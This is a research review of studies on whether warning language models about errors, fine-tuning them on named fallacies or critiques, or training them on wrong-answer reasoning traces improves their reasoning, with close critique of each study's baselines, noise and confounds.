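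Zhang and colleagues credit explicit lessons, and Alazraki and colleagues found explanations unhelpful, but the two studies tested different kinds of guidance. Zhang and colleagues' lessons were general and came without the wrong solutions, while each of Alazraki and colleagues' explanations concerned one wrong solution already in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tried an existing method that uses wrong examples without lessons, and found that it helped little or not at all. That method makes its wrong examples by shuffling the numbers and equations in a correct solution. This produces nonsense rather than mistakes a model would be likely to make, so a model may learn little from them.

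Marking the wrong solution as wrong probably also matters. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that newer models can give worse answers after a common wrong answer is placed earlier in the conversation, as if they had already given it, and not marked as a mistake. Van Peppen's students, who also had to work out for themselves which of two solutions was faulty, gained no more than those who practiced in other ways.

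### When warnings get in the way

Nobody seems to have repeated Yoshida's comparison on the strongest current reasoning models, which write long reasoning traces before they answer. There is some weak evidence that warnings become less useful, or even harmful, as models improve.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave three OpenAI models rules for avoiding common errors on GSM8K, such as using outside knowledge that the problem didn't call for. On 100 problems, GPT-4o got 97 right with the rules and 93 with a plain request to think step by step. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 got 94.0 percent right with the rules and 96.4 percent without them. In one problem, a girl sells lemonade at $2 a cup on Monday and "at the same price" on Tuesday. With the rules, GPT-5 replied that this could mean the same total price and gave no answer.

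The lemonade example makes sense, because a model that follows a ban on common sense will misread ordinary English. But this instruction was much blunter than Yoshida's five questions, and the study has other weaknesses. Khan ran each prompt only once per problem, and the result for GPT-4o depends on four problems. The paper says the rules prevented an error on one problem, but the model also got that problem right without them. It also identifies GPT-5 by a version dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released the model.

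Another possibility is that a few warnings help but a long list doesn't. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) includes notes from an AI agent that searched for the best prompt for mathematics word problems. Its best prompt combined a four-step method with seven warnings, including one that "three times fewer" means dividing by three. The prompt raised accuracy from 88.4 to 90.8 percent. The agent then tried 13 changes, including further warnings, and each lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.8 points.

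The agent concluded that too many warnings confuse the model. That may be right, but the agent had kept this prompt because it scored highest, so the score was probably partly luck, and most changes to the prompt would score lower even if they did no harm. Small differences in wording also had large effects. When the agent replaced an instruction to look for the specific error with one to trust the original work unless an error turned up, accuracy fell by 2.8 points, more than the total gain from the method and all seven warnings.

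Outside mathematics, the effect of a warning seems to depend on the error. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts warning against several kinds of bias on three models from 2024. The prompts made the models much less likely to favor whichever answer came first in a list, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points on problems about judgment, including those that test for the sunk cost fallacy. Huang and colleagues compared these prompts with ones that encouraged the bias, so we can't tell how either kind would compare with an ordinary prompt. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds that biases researchers have reduced in one setting often return when the context changes.

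A fixed list of warnings will always include some that don't apply to a given problem. In *CoMem*, Shen, Shen and Yao (2026) avoided this by predicting the likely mistakes for each problem separately. They kept a record of problems that a model had failed, both those it later solved and those it never solved. For each new problem, a fine-tuned copy of the model looked up one similar problem of each kind and predicted how an attempt might go wrong. The researchers then added these predictions to the original model's prompt. They had filtered generic advice out of the copy's training data.

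Shen and colleagues report that their method outperformed methods in which the model reflects only on its own failed attempts. It also helped on out-of-domain tests, though these were mostly harder or different sets of the same kinds of task, such as competition mathematics and programming. This is the most encouraging evidence here that warnings about errors can help on unfamiliar problems. But the models had several attempts at each problem and received feedback after failures, which they wouldn't normally get in use. The researchers also used two small models with extended reasoning turned off.

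*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found no sign that the reasoning models were less biased. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias either. A specific warning might therefore help these models where extra reasoning doesn't, but the study didn't test any warnings.

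## Fine-tuning models on named fallacies and on critiques

Fine-tuning is more like a course than prompting is, because its effects last. In *Reason from Fallacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave five models something very like a traditional course on fallacies. They fine-tuned the models on twelve named fallacies, then tested them on general logic problems. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who put error labels into prompts.) The models, Llama 2 and its relatives, date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But the study is one of the few that compare training on labels alone with training on something richer.

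### A fallacy course for Llama 2

Li and colleagues started with 67 simple statements, such as "Peter visited China last year." GPT-4 turned each one into twelve bad arguments, one for each fallacy, and people proofread the results. For the fallacy of generalizing from too few cases, for example, GPT-4 added that Peter is European and concluded that all Europeans have been to China.

Three other fallacies are also common in textbooks: inferring a cause without evidence (the mayor's mistake), circular reasoning and attacking the person. The list also includes appeals to popular opinion, emotion or authority; false choices; attacks on an exaggerated version of an opponent's view; changes of subject; and conclusions that don't follow from their premises. The last category, "intentional fallacy," is a catch-all for attempts to win an argument without evidence, such as claiming that Peter must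 have visited China because nobody can prove he didn't.

Each argument supplied material for five tasks.

1. Identify: say whether the argument contains a fallacy.
2. Classify: read the definition of a fallacy and pick the argument that commits it.
3. Deduce: given a premise, pick the conclusion that would produce the named fallacy.
4. Deduce backward: given a conclusion, pick the premise that would produce the named fallacy.
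5. Correct: rewrite the argument without the fallacy.

Li and colleagues trained the models on the first four tasks and held back the fifth as a test. They meant the two deduction tasks to teach why an argument is fallacious, but these tasks don't contain a full explanation. The model gets a general definition and has to complete a bad argument, but it isn't shown what good reasoning would look like.

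The tests came from four existing collections. LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor contain questions about short written arguments. TaxiNLI covers how a statement relates to a passage, for instance whether the statement contradicts the passage, and FOLIO covers formal deduction. Some of the questions resemble the course material. In one from LogiQA, investigators interview twenty volunteers born under Gemini, find them unusually sociable, and conclude that birth signs affect personality. The right answer is that unsociable people would probably have refused to take part.

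Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model in three ways: on the tests' own training questions alone, on those questions plus 2,900 labeled fallacious sentences from an older collection, or on those questions plus 2,900 examples from the new course. These are the results for Llama 2 13B, the larger of the two Llama models.

| Test | Original data | With labeled fallacies | With the course |
|---|---|---|---|
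| LogiQA 2.0 | 45.55% | 44.66% | 47.90% |
| ReClor | 47.20% | 46.20% | 50.20% |
| TaxiNLI | 68.54% | 40.60% | 73.70% |
| FOLIO | 61.76% | 62.25% | 66.18% |

The course raised the score in all 20 comparisons (five models on four tests), by 3.4 points on average. The labeled fallacies lowered the score in 14 comparisons and raised it in five. One model's 28-point drop on TaxiNLI was probably caused by a failed training run, since the other four models lost between 0.2 and 3.9 points on that test. Excluding that drop, the labeled fallacies lowered scores by about one point on average.

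The two sets of examples differ in too many other ways to show that labels are useless and explanations work. Li and colleagues describe the labeled collection as raw and unclean, and some of its entries are quiz questions or definitions, while the course was tidy and proofread. The course also included 500 valid sentences, which matter because most of the untrained models tended to call valid sentences fallacious. It consisted of multiple-choice questions, like several of the tests. A fairer comparison would have attached bare labels to the course's own arguments and added the same valid sentences to both sets.

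### What happens when part of the course is missing

Li and colleagues also retrained Llama 2 13B with one part of the course removed at a time. Its average score on the four tests was 55.8 percent without the course and 59.5 percent with the full course. The average fell to about 57.3 percent when any one of the identification, classification or backward deduction tasks was removed, and to 58.2 percent when the other deduction task was removed. So classification, the task most like labeling, seems to have helped at least as much as the tasks meant to teach why an argument is fallacious. But each removal also shrank the training data, and more data from the course generally helped.

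Leaving any one of the twelve fallacies out of the course lowered the average score by between 1.2 and 2.1 points. If each drop measured that fallacy's contribution, each of the twelve would account for roughly a third or more of the total gain of 3.7 points, which is hard to believe. The run with the complete course probably scored a little high by chance. The twelve reduced courses averaged 57.9 percent, so the real benefit for this model may be closer to two points than four.

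Some of the detailed results also look like noise. Leaving out personal attacks lowered the TaxiNLI score by four points, while leaving out invalid deductions didn't lower it at all, even though TaxiNLI tests whether one statement follows from another. Li and colleagues report averages of three runs, yet every FOLIO score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 204. The three runs may have been identical, in which case they can't be used to estimate how much the results vary by chance.

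We can be fairly confident that the course helped, since every model did better with it on every test. It is less clear how far the benefit extends, because every model also trained on questions from the same collections as the tests, so none of the tests was out-of-domain. In a separate experiment, models that trained on 60 examples of each of the first four tasks got better at the fifth, correcting fallacies. That suggests that learning to recognize errors helps models fix them. But the training also included ordinary conversations, which may have contributed to the gain, and Li and colleagues compared the models only with untrained ones.

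Later work on fallacies has mostly focused on recognizing them. Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Lead*, broke fallacy classification into a series of yes-or-no questions, which made models significantly better at it. *Addressing Logical Fallacies In Scientific Reasoning From Large Language Models* (2025) proposes training models to reject invalid patterns as well as affirm valid ones, and supports this with a mathematical argument. Neither shows whether training like Li and colleagues' would make a current model reason better.

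### Learning to write critiques

A second approach trains models on explanations of errors without naming the type of error. In an early example, *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 found the faulty step in a wrong solution, explained the error and corrected it. Models trained on both these corrections and ordinary solutions did better than models trained on ordinary solutions alone.

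Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, went further and trained models only on critiques. Each training example contained a question, an answer to it and a critique of that answer by GPT-4o, which the model learned to write. In the critiques, GPT-4o checked the steps, pointed out mistakes and judged whether the answer was right. It judged about 56 percent of the answers to be correct, so the model also learned to approve sound work. On the test, the model answered new questions without writing critiques, so the test measured how well it avoided errors rather than how well it recognized them.

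The usual alternative is imitation, in which the model learns to write out solutions. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of imitation data, each with 50,000 examples, as many as there were critiques. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Untrained | Best imitation | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
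| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Wang and colleagues put the advantage of training on critiques over imitation at 4 to 10 points. Their comparison is better controlled than Li and colleagues' because GPT-4o wrote both the critiques and the solutions in one of the imitation sets, using the same questions. Critiques are longer than solutions, but when Wang and colleagues used only short critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 percent, against 50.4 for imitation. Training on critiques helped even though about a fifth of the 50 that the researchers inspected contained errors, such as missing a mistake or criticizing something that was correct.

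However, imitation may have been a weak baseline. It barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K it lowered that model's score from 85.4 to 77.4 percent or less. Training on critiques raised the score to 88.8 percent. Part of the advantage may be that imitation replaces a model's own way of solving problems with someone else's, and learning to criticize does not.

More training might also have helped imitation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models imitating long reasoning traces can get worse at other subjects before they get better, so a short training run can understate what imitation achieves. Wang and colleagues' models went through their data only once. The solutions in that data weren't long reasoning traces, though, so it is uncertain whether the models would have followed the same pattern.

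After training on critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on two tests that go beyond mathematics, from 31.0 to 39.4 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 39.3 to 47.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. But Wang and colleagues didn't give the imitation models these tests, and about a third of the training questions were about subjects other than mathematics. They did compare the methods on two tests of general usefulness. The model trained on critiques scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (6.49 against 5.41 for the best imitation model), and about the same on a test of following precise instructions.

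The models made fewer errors but couldn't reliably find the ones they made. When they criticized and revised their own answers, they missed real mistakes, objected to correct steps, and did worse than when they answered directly.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, found that training a model on critiques of solutions to one problem was enough for a large gain. This is surprising if critiques teach a model about errors, because the model should then need to see many kinds of problem. The problem in the study concerns the pressure of wind on a sail, which depends on the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. Ten models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models critiqued every solution. After filtering, 600 critiques remained.

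The comparison group was trained to imitate 600 correct solutions to the same problem. Three of the models also have a result from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The table again shows averages on six mathematics tests, though the set of tests is slightly different.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Critiques | Reinforcement learning |
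|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1% | 18.5% | 32.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 22.9% | 42.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 36.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 15.4% | 21.7% | 19.0% |

The gap between 42.2 percent after training on critiques and 22.9 percent after imitation exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because imitation made the model worse. That is to be expected from training on 600 solutions to a single problem. The untrained model's score may also be too low. Other researchers measured it at 32.2 percent in a stricter evaluation, which would reduce the gain from critiques from 15 points to 10.

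The critiques worked best when the solutions came from ten models rather than one. This is roughly what the practice view predicts, because ten models make a wider range of mistakes. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B made most of the gain even with solutions from a single model, scoring about 38 percent.

The model probably wasn't learning from the content of the critiques. The paper prints one training example in full, and the critique in it is wrong. The solution gives the wind speed as 12 miles per hour, and the critique marks this as correct after a check in which 1,728 × 4 ÷ 256 comes to 32. The result should be 27, and the correct speed is about 12.7 miles per hour. One bad example out of 600 might not matter, but about a fifth of the critiques checked in the earlier study also had errors.

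Wang and colleagues also tried logic problems, and here they did include imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of one problem about causes.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 24.0% | 27.5% | 41.5% |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 5.0% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| Arithmetic with times and dates | 2.5% | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Only the first test resembles the training problem, so this looks like far transfer, but the model may not have learned anything about errors. Critiques of a problem about times and dates raised the score on ambiguous pronouns to 28.3 percent, slightly above the 24.2 percent reached with critiques of a pronoun problem. If the model had been learning about particular mistakes, the pronoun critiques should have helped more. The 5 percent score before fine-tuning is so low that the model, which was built for mathematics, may often have failed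 to answer in the expected form. Almost any practice at analyzing a problem and stating a verdict could have fixed that.

### Gains from random rewards

Results on Qwen's mathematics models also warrant caution for a more general reason. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, therefore produced about three quarters of the gain. They often failed to improve Llama and OLMo, a family of open models.

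Shao and colleagues argue that the training amplified a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and training with random rewards raised the share of answers in which it does this from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Their training method limits how far a single update can change the model, and they show that this limit can favor what the model already tends to do.

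Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists two rival explanations. The first is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest. The second explanation is that the size of the gains depends on how strong the model is to begin with, and some researchers have found gains outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained OLMo, Qwen and Llama models with random text in place of the questions and gave random rewards. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the text.

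A simpler problem is that some baselines are wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models, and found discrepancies. If a paper understates what a model could do before training, some of the improvement it reports did not come from the training.

Shao and colleagues' mechanism can't explain the gains from critiques, because critique fine-tuning involves no rewards. Not all training improves Qwen's models either, since imitation training on a single problem made them worse. But a large gain on these models still doesn't show that they learned what the training data was meant to teach. They may already have had the ability and needed only a little training to use it. Wang and colleagues seem to agree, since they describe their method as "unleashing"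 abilities from the first round of training.

The results on other models and newer tests fit this reading fairly well. Llama-3.2-3B gained 4.2 points from the one-problem critiques, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 14.9. In the larger study, DeepSeek-Math-7B gained 3.5 points over imitation, the smallest advantage of the three models. The one-problem critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 3.8 points on AIME 2025, compared with 17.8 on MATH-500 and 23.1 on another older test. Contest problems are also harder, so the smaller gain on AIME isn't decisive. But it would be reasonable to expect critiques to add a few points to a model's math scores rather than 15 or 20.

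Researchers could test this inexpensively by shuffling the critiques, so that each one discusses a different solution from the one shown, or by reversing their verdicts. If the model still improved by ten points, the improvement couldn't have come from learning what was wrong with the solutions.

### Critiques for models that already reason well

Current reasoning models often check their own work, so they may gain less from training on critiques. Wang and colleagues report mixed results from training strong reasoning models on critiques for a single problem. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, had more success fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,730 examples, many of which contained a critique and, where needed, a corrected solution. Its average score on five tests rose from 51.1 to 61.9 percent, compared with 53.9 percent after imitation training on the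 same questions.

Here the model also wrote critiques during the test and could revise its answer up to three times, so the gain combines better reasoning with extra attempts. Extra attempts alone did not produce the full gain, since the original model improved only to 53.7 percent when it could reconsider. The largest gain was on GPQA's science questions, from 20.7 to 44.4 percent, although the training problems were mathematical. This is weak evidence of far transfer because the original model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. It was probably failing to give its answers properly, and another model of the same size in the same comparison scored 51.9 percent.

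*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a smaller, more recent experiment that found no reliable benefit. A stronger model marked the error in each of a model's wrong solutions and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models on corrections they verified. The corrections didn't reliably help the models recover from an error, and sometimes made them less accurate in general. The experiment used only about 100 questions, so it is weak evidence. But the corrections were accurate and specific, so they should have helped if explaining mistakes is what improves a model's reasoning.

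### Choosing the practice by type of error

Researchers can also use the names of errors to choose which mistakes a model should study, without making the names part of the lesson. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *LEMMA*. They adapted the list of error types from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, the study that put labels into prompts, and worked out how often models make each type. Misreading the question was the most common. They then had GPT-4o write wrong solutions of each type in roughly the same proportions.

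Pan and colleagues cut off each wrong solution after its first mistake. Some of these solutions came from the model they were training. GPT-4o then explained the mistake in a sentence or two and either fixed the step or restarted the solution. They trained the model on the mistake, explanation and correction as one continuous text.

Llama-3-8B averaged 62.4 percent on seven mathematics tests after this training, compared with 58.3 percent after imitating GPT-4o's correct solutions. The best rival method, using the same teacher and number of examples, averaged 60.1 percent. Five of the seven tests came from collections outside the training data, but all seven tested mathematics, so this is mostly near transfer.

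To test what the typed errors contributed, Pan and colleagues replaced them with more of the model's own mistakes, keeping the total number of examples the same. Accuracy on MATH fell from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. This large drop doesn't show that the types mattered, because the replacement mistakes were also less varied and came from a weaker model than GPT-4o, which wrote the typed errors. Pan and colleagues didn't test the same number of mistakes written by GPT-4o without a list of types. Cutting off the wrong solutions at the first error mattered more, since accuracy fell to 22.8 percent when they continued past it.

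Unlike Yoshida and colleagues in their study of prompts, Pan and colleagues checked which errors became rarer. After the training, the model made fewer errors of every type on MATH. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions also improved accuracy, but the model misapplied formulas more often than before.

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, use error types to choose a model's practice questions. One model writes questions and another, the solver, learns to answer them. When the solver makes a mistake, a third model compares the solver's reasoning with a better attempt and records the cause in general terms, such as not checking when a formula applies. The first model then writes new questions that target the most common causes. The solver trains on these questions but never sees the names of its errors.

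With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.3 percent on five mathematics tests and 38.8 percent on four tests of general reasoning. An earlier method, which let the question writer choose without a diagnosis, reached 67.8 and 36.2 percent. OctoThinker-8B, which is from outside the Qwen family, gained more, improving by 6.7 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. Wei and colleagues also improved how they filter out unreliable questions, so the gains can't all be credited to the diagnoses. The method also marks an answer wrong when it differs from the solver's most common answer, which may be mistaken.

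Other researchers doubt the value of sorting errors by their content at all, and two recent methods don't require a teacher to know what an error is called. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) sorts errors by how a model fails when it tries the same problem repeatedly. A model that usually reaches the same wrong answer gets several arguments against that answer, one whose wrong answers vary gets a complete solution, and one that fails only now and then gets a small correction. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) discusses rewards that depend on where the first error falls, so a solution that goes wrong late earns more than one that goes wrong immediately.

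Naming an error does seem to give a model useful information. In *MMErroR* (2026), models saw faulty reasoning about questions with images, and naming the type of error helped them reach the right answer more than pointing to the faulty step did. In the earlier tests of labels in prompts, the label may have helped only because it revealed that there was a mistake. The *MMErroR* result partly addresses this concern, because pointing to the faulty step also reveals that there is a mistake.

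Among training studies, *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of the names alone. The researchers trained a model to grade each step of other models' solutions. Before scoring a step, the grader marks whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a misused formula, and whether it contradicts the question or an earlier step. In one version, the researchers merged the two error types into one.

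| Test | Two types of error | One merged type |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting subtle errors (PRMBench) | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| Finding the first error (ProcessBench) | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| Helping another model choose its next step | 48.3 | 45.4 |

Separating the two types helped on all three tests, though hardly at all on the first. The last row is the most relevant to reasoning. In that test, another model solved mathematics problems while the grader picked the best of several possible next steps, and separating the types raised the score by about three points. But the grader learned just two broad types, which are much less specific than a list of twelve fallacies, and the model that solved the problems had no training on errors.

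## Fine-tuning models on wrong reasoning without labels

Wei and colleagues hid the names of errors from their model but still used them to choose its practice questions. Other researchers use no names at all. They fine-tune a model to imitate solutions that reached the wrong answer, without indicating that the answer is wrong, and the model often gets better at reasoning anyway. These gains can't depend on labels, and they may not depend on the errors either, because a solution with a wrong answer can contain a lot of sound reasoning.

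### Imitating wrong answers

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used Qwen3-8B to generate reasoning traces for mathematics problems and for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. They sorted the traces into right and wrong by whether the final answer matched the official one. They then discarded the longest traces and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones, about 3,600 of each for mathematics and 8,700 of each for MMLU. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on the right traces, the wrong traces or both. Unlike critique fine-tuning data, the training data contained no comments on the solutions.

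The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column covers a planning test and a medical exam.

| Training traces | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.95% | 44.49% | 43.03% |
| Mathematics, right answers | 53.51% | 51.44% | 50.99% |
| Mathematics, wrong answers | 53.48% | 66.19% | 55.40% |
| Mathematics, both | 52.66% | 65.60% | 55.17% |
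| MMLU, right answers | 50.44% | 64.96% | 57.29% |
| MMLU, wrong answers | 54.05% | 62.16% | 58.00% |
| MMLU, both | 50.46% | 65.20% | 57.47% |

Training on right and wrong mathematics traces improved the model's mathematics equally. But on general reasoning, an out-of-domain test, the model trained on wrong traces scored almost 15 points higher than the one trained on right traces. The pattern was the same for all five models, with an average lead of 12 points.

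With MMLU as the training data, the advantage of training on wrong answers is much smaller and less consistent. On mathematics, which is now out-of-domain, training on wrong answers beat training on right ones by only 2 points on average. Three of the five models did better with wrong answers, and two did slightly better with right ones. On general reasoning, four of the five did better with right answers. Some of the remaining lead in mathematics could be chance, since one of the four mathematics tests has only 40 problems and each model tried each problem once. A difference of four problems on that test accounts for 2.5 of the 3.6 points by which wrong answers helped Qwen2.5-7B.

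### Varied failures and valid steps

Tian and colleagues think that wrong solutions force a model to learn something more general because they fail in many different ways, which makes them harder to fit. They think a model soon learns a narrow routine for producing right solutions, since these resemble one another. They also point out that many wrong traces contain valid steps. In one, Qwen3-8B has to find a driver's average speed from a graph. It reads off the right points, counts the hours correctly and divides. Its only mistake is to take each line on the grid to be 40 miles instead of 20, so it gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32.

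Two observations fit this explanation. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the training text, and early in training the loss fell more slowly on wrong traces than on right ones. Models trained on wrong traces also explored more alternatives as they wrote. They used words like "wait" and "maybe" more often and were more likely to find a right answer to out-of-domain questions when given several tries.

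The explanation also led to a training method, GLOW, which uses all the traces and gives each one a weight:

*w* = α × (1 − σ(βΔ))

Here Δ is how much the loss on that trace has fallen since the previous pass through the data. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α and β are settings the researchers choose. A trace gets a weight of α/2 if the model has made no progress on it, and a weight near zero if it has made a lot. After training on mathematics with these weights, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2 percent in mathematics and 67.3 percent in general reasoning, slightly better than with any of the unweighted sets. In a check on the 3B model, the share of wrong traces among the most heavily weighted examples peaked early in training, at 75 to 80 percent. The method needs no labels for whether a trace contains an error or what kind of error it is.

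However, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on right mathematics answers did not get worse at other subjects with more training, although it should have if right answers cause overfitting. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.3 percent after five passes over the answers to 32.7 percent after twenty. The score of the model trained on wrong answers rose from 44.0 to 53.7 percent. Overfitting might have lowered the first model's score before the fifth pass, but then fifteen more passes should have lowered it further.

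### Were the wrong answers wrong?

To show how varied the failures were, Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each wrong trace to one of nine classes of error. They used the classes only for analysis and never showed them to the models in training. In the mathematics set, Gemini put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong traces in a class called "evaluation system errors." According to the instructions in the paper's appendix, this class covers traces marked wrong because the official answer is incorrect or because the grading program misread a correct answer. If Gemini was right, about 71 percent of the "wrong" mathematics traces were probably fine.

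Gemini may have overcounted faulty official answers, since it had to choose a single class for each trace. But grading faults of this kind are common. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a set of supposedly incorrect answers from *Spurious Rewards*, the study that also tried random rewards, and found that at least 16 percent were correct. They removed these and used the rest as the answer key for reinforcement learning, so that the model earned rewards for matching wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with a correct key, and no higher than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

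The pattern of grading faults in *Learning from Mistakes* counts against the idea that the models learned from errors. Only 23 percent of the wrong MMLU traces were in the grading class, so most of that set contained real mistakes, while most of the mathematics set apparently didn't. If varied mistakes were what helped, the out-of-domain lead should have been larger after training on MMLU. Instead, it was 2 points on mathematics after training on MMLU and 12 points on general reasoning after training on mathematics. This comparison is rough, because the two sets differ in other ways too.

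### Why did right answers do so badly?

Grading faults could explain why the "wrong" traces worked as well as the right ones, but not why they worked so much better. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, because they also trained Qwen2.5-7B on right or wrong mathematics traces and tested it on MMLU-Pro.

| Study | Right answers | Wrong answers |
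|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 32.7% | 53.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 50.6% | 48.7% |

The models trained on wrong answers did about equally well in the two studies. The odd result is the 32.7 percent from training on right answers, so we should look for a problem with that training data rather than a benefit of using wrong answers.

One possible explanation is the answer format. MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice, with up to ten options, and a model that has practiced on mathematics problems might give a number or a phrase instead of a letter. Filtering could make this worse. A grading program recognizes short, standard answers most easily, so the right set would contain mostly these, and the wrong set would contain more unusual ones.

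There are signs that answer format mattered. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66 percent on MMLU before any fine-tuning but only 0.5 percent on MMLU-Pro. Guessing would give around 10 percent, so it must usually have failed to answer in the expected format. Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well when trained on both kinds of trace as on wrong ones alone, which suggests that the right traces lacked something but did no harm. The large deficit also disappeared when the training questions came from MMLU, where both sets of traces gave practice at choosing an option. But on the medical exam, which is also multiple-choice, Qwen2.5-7B did only 3 points worse with right traces than with wrong ones. Format probably explains part of the gap, but we can't say how much, because Tian and colleagues don't report how many answers the grader couldn't parse.

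The right and wrong traces may also have come from different problems. Models fail more often on hard problems, so sorting traces by answer also sorts them by difficulty. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2025, while one trained on only the 421 traces with right answers scored 43.3 percent. But filtering had removed more than half the traces, including many of the long ones on hard problems. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) used the same problems for both kinds of trace, with 19,000 of each. Models trained on the wrong traces still improved a lot in mathematics, but they did 5 to 10 percent worse than models trained on the right ones.

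Yu and colleagues drew traces with right and wrong answers from the same 3,000 problems, though not in equal numbers for each problem. In mathematics, models trained on the wrong answers reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones. On tests of science, programming and general knowledge, the two groups usually scored within about a point of each other. These differences seem a better estimate of the effect than a lead of 12 points.

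Yu and colleagues also tested models on the same problems used in training. Qwen3-4B-Base had solved about 13 percent of them before training. After training only on wrong answers to those problems, it solved 34.6 percent, compared with 36.4 percent after training on right answers. A model that had memorized the wrong answers would have got worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn methods from these traces, such as breaking a problem into parts and completing a long calculation. This would also explain why a mistake somewhere in the trace matters so little.

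### How much flawed reasoning a model tolerates

This tolerance has a limit, which Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) looked for in *Shape of Thought*. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write solutions to problems from the MATH collection, then trained the smaller Gemma-2-2B on them. For some training sets, they asked the larger model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer. The scores are the best from each training run.

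| Training data | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Solutions written by people | 17% |
| Model's solutions with right answers | 23% |
| Model's solutions with wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary wrong solutions was about as useful as fine-tuning on a set in which three quarters of the solutions had right answers. Fine-tuning on thoroughly flawed solutions made the model worse. So wrong solutions helped the model to the extent that they were partly right.

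Chandra and colleagues also read a few solutions by hand. Six of ten Gemma solutions with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of these flawed solutions was for a problem in which a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Gemma counted some programs twice and missed others, but still reached the correct total of nine. Sorting solutions by final answer is therefore a poor way to separate good reasoning from bad.

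The paper claims that wrong solutions can be better training data than correct ones written by people. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 40 percent after training on wrong solutions and 29 percent after training on human ones. But people write in a style unfamiliar to the model. When the larger Gemma model reworded the human solutions for MATH without changing their content, Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 30 to 37 percent, higher than with any other training set. The advantage of wrong solutions over human ones therefore seems to come mostly from style.

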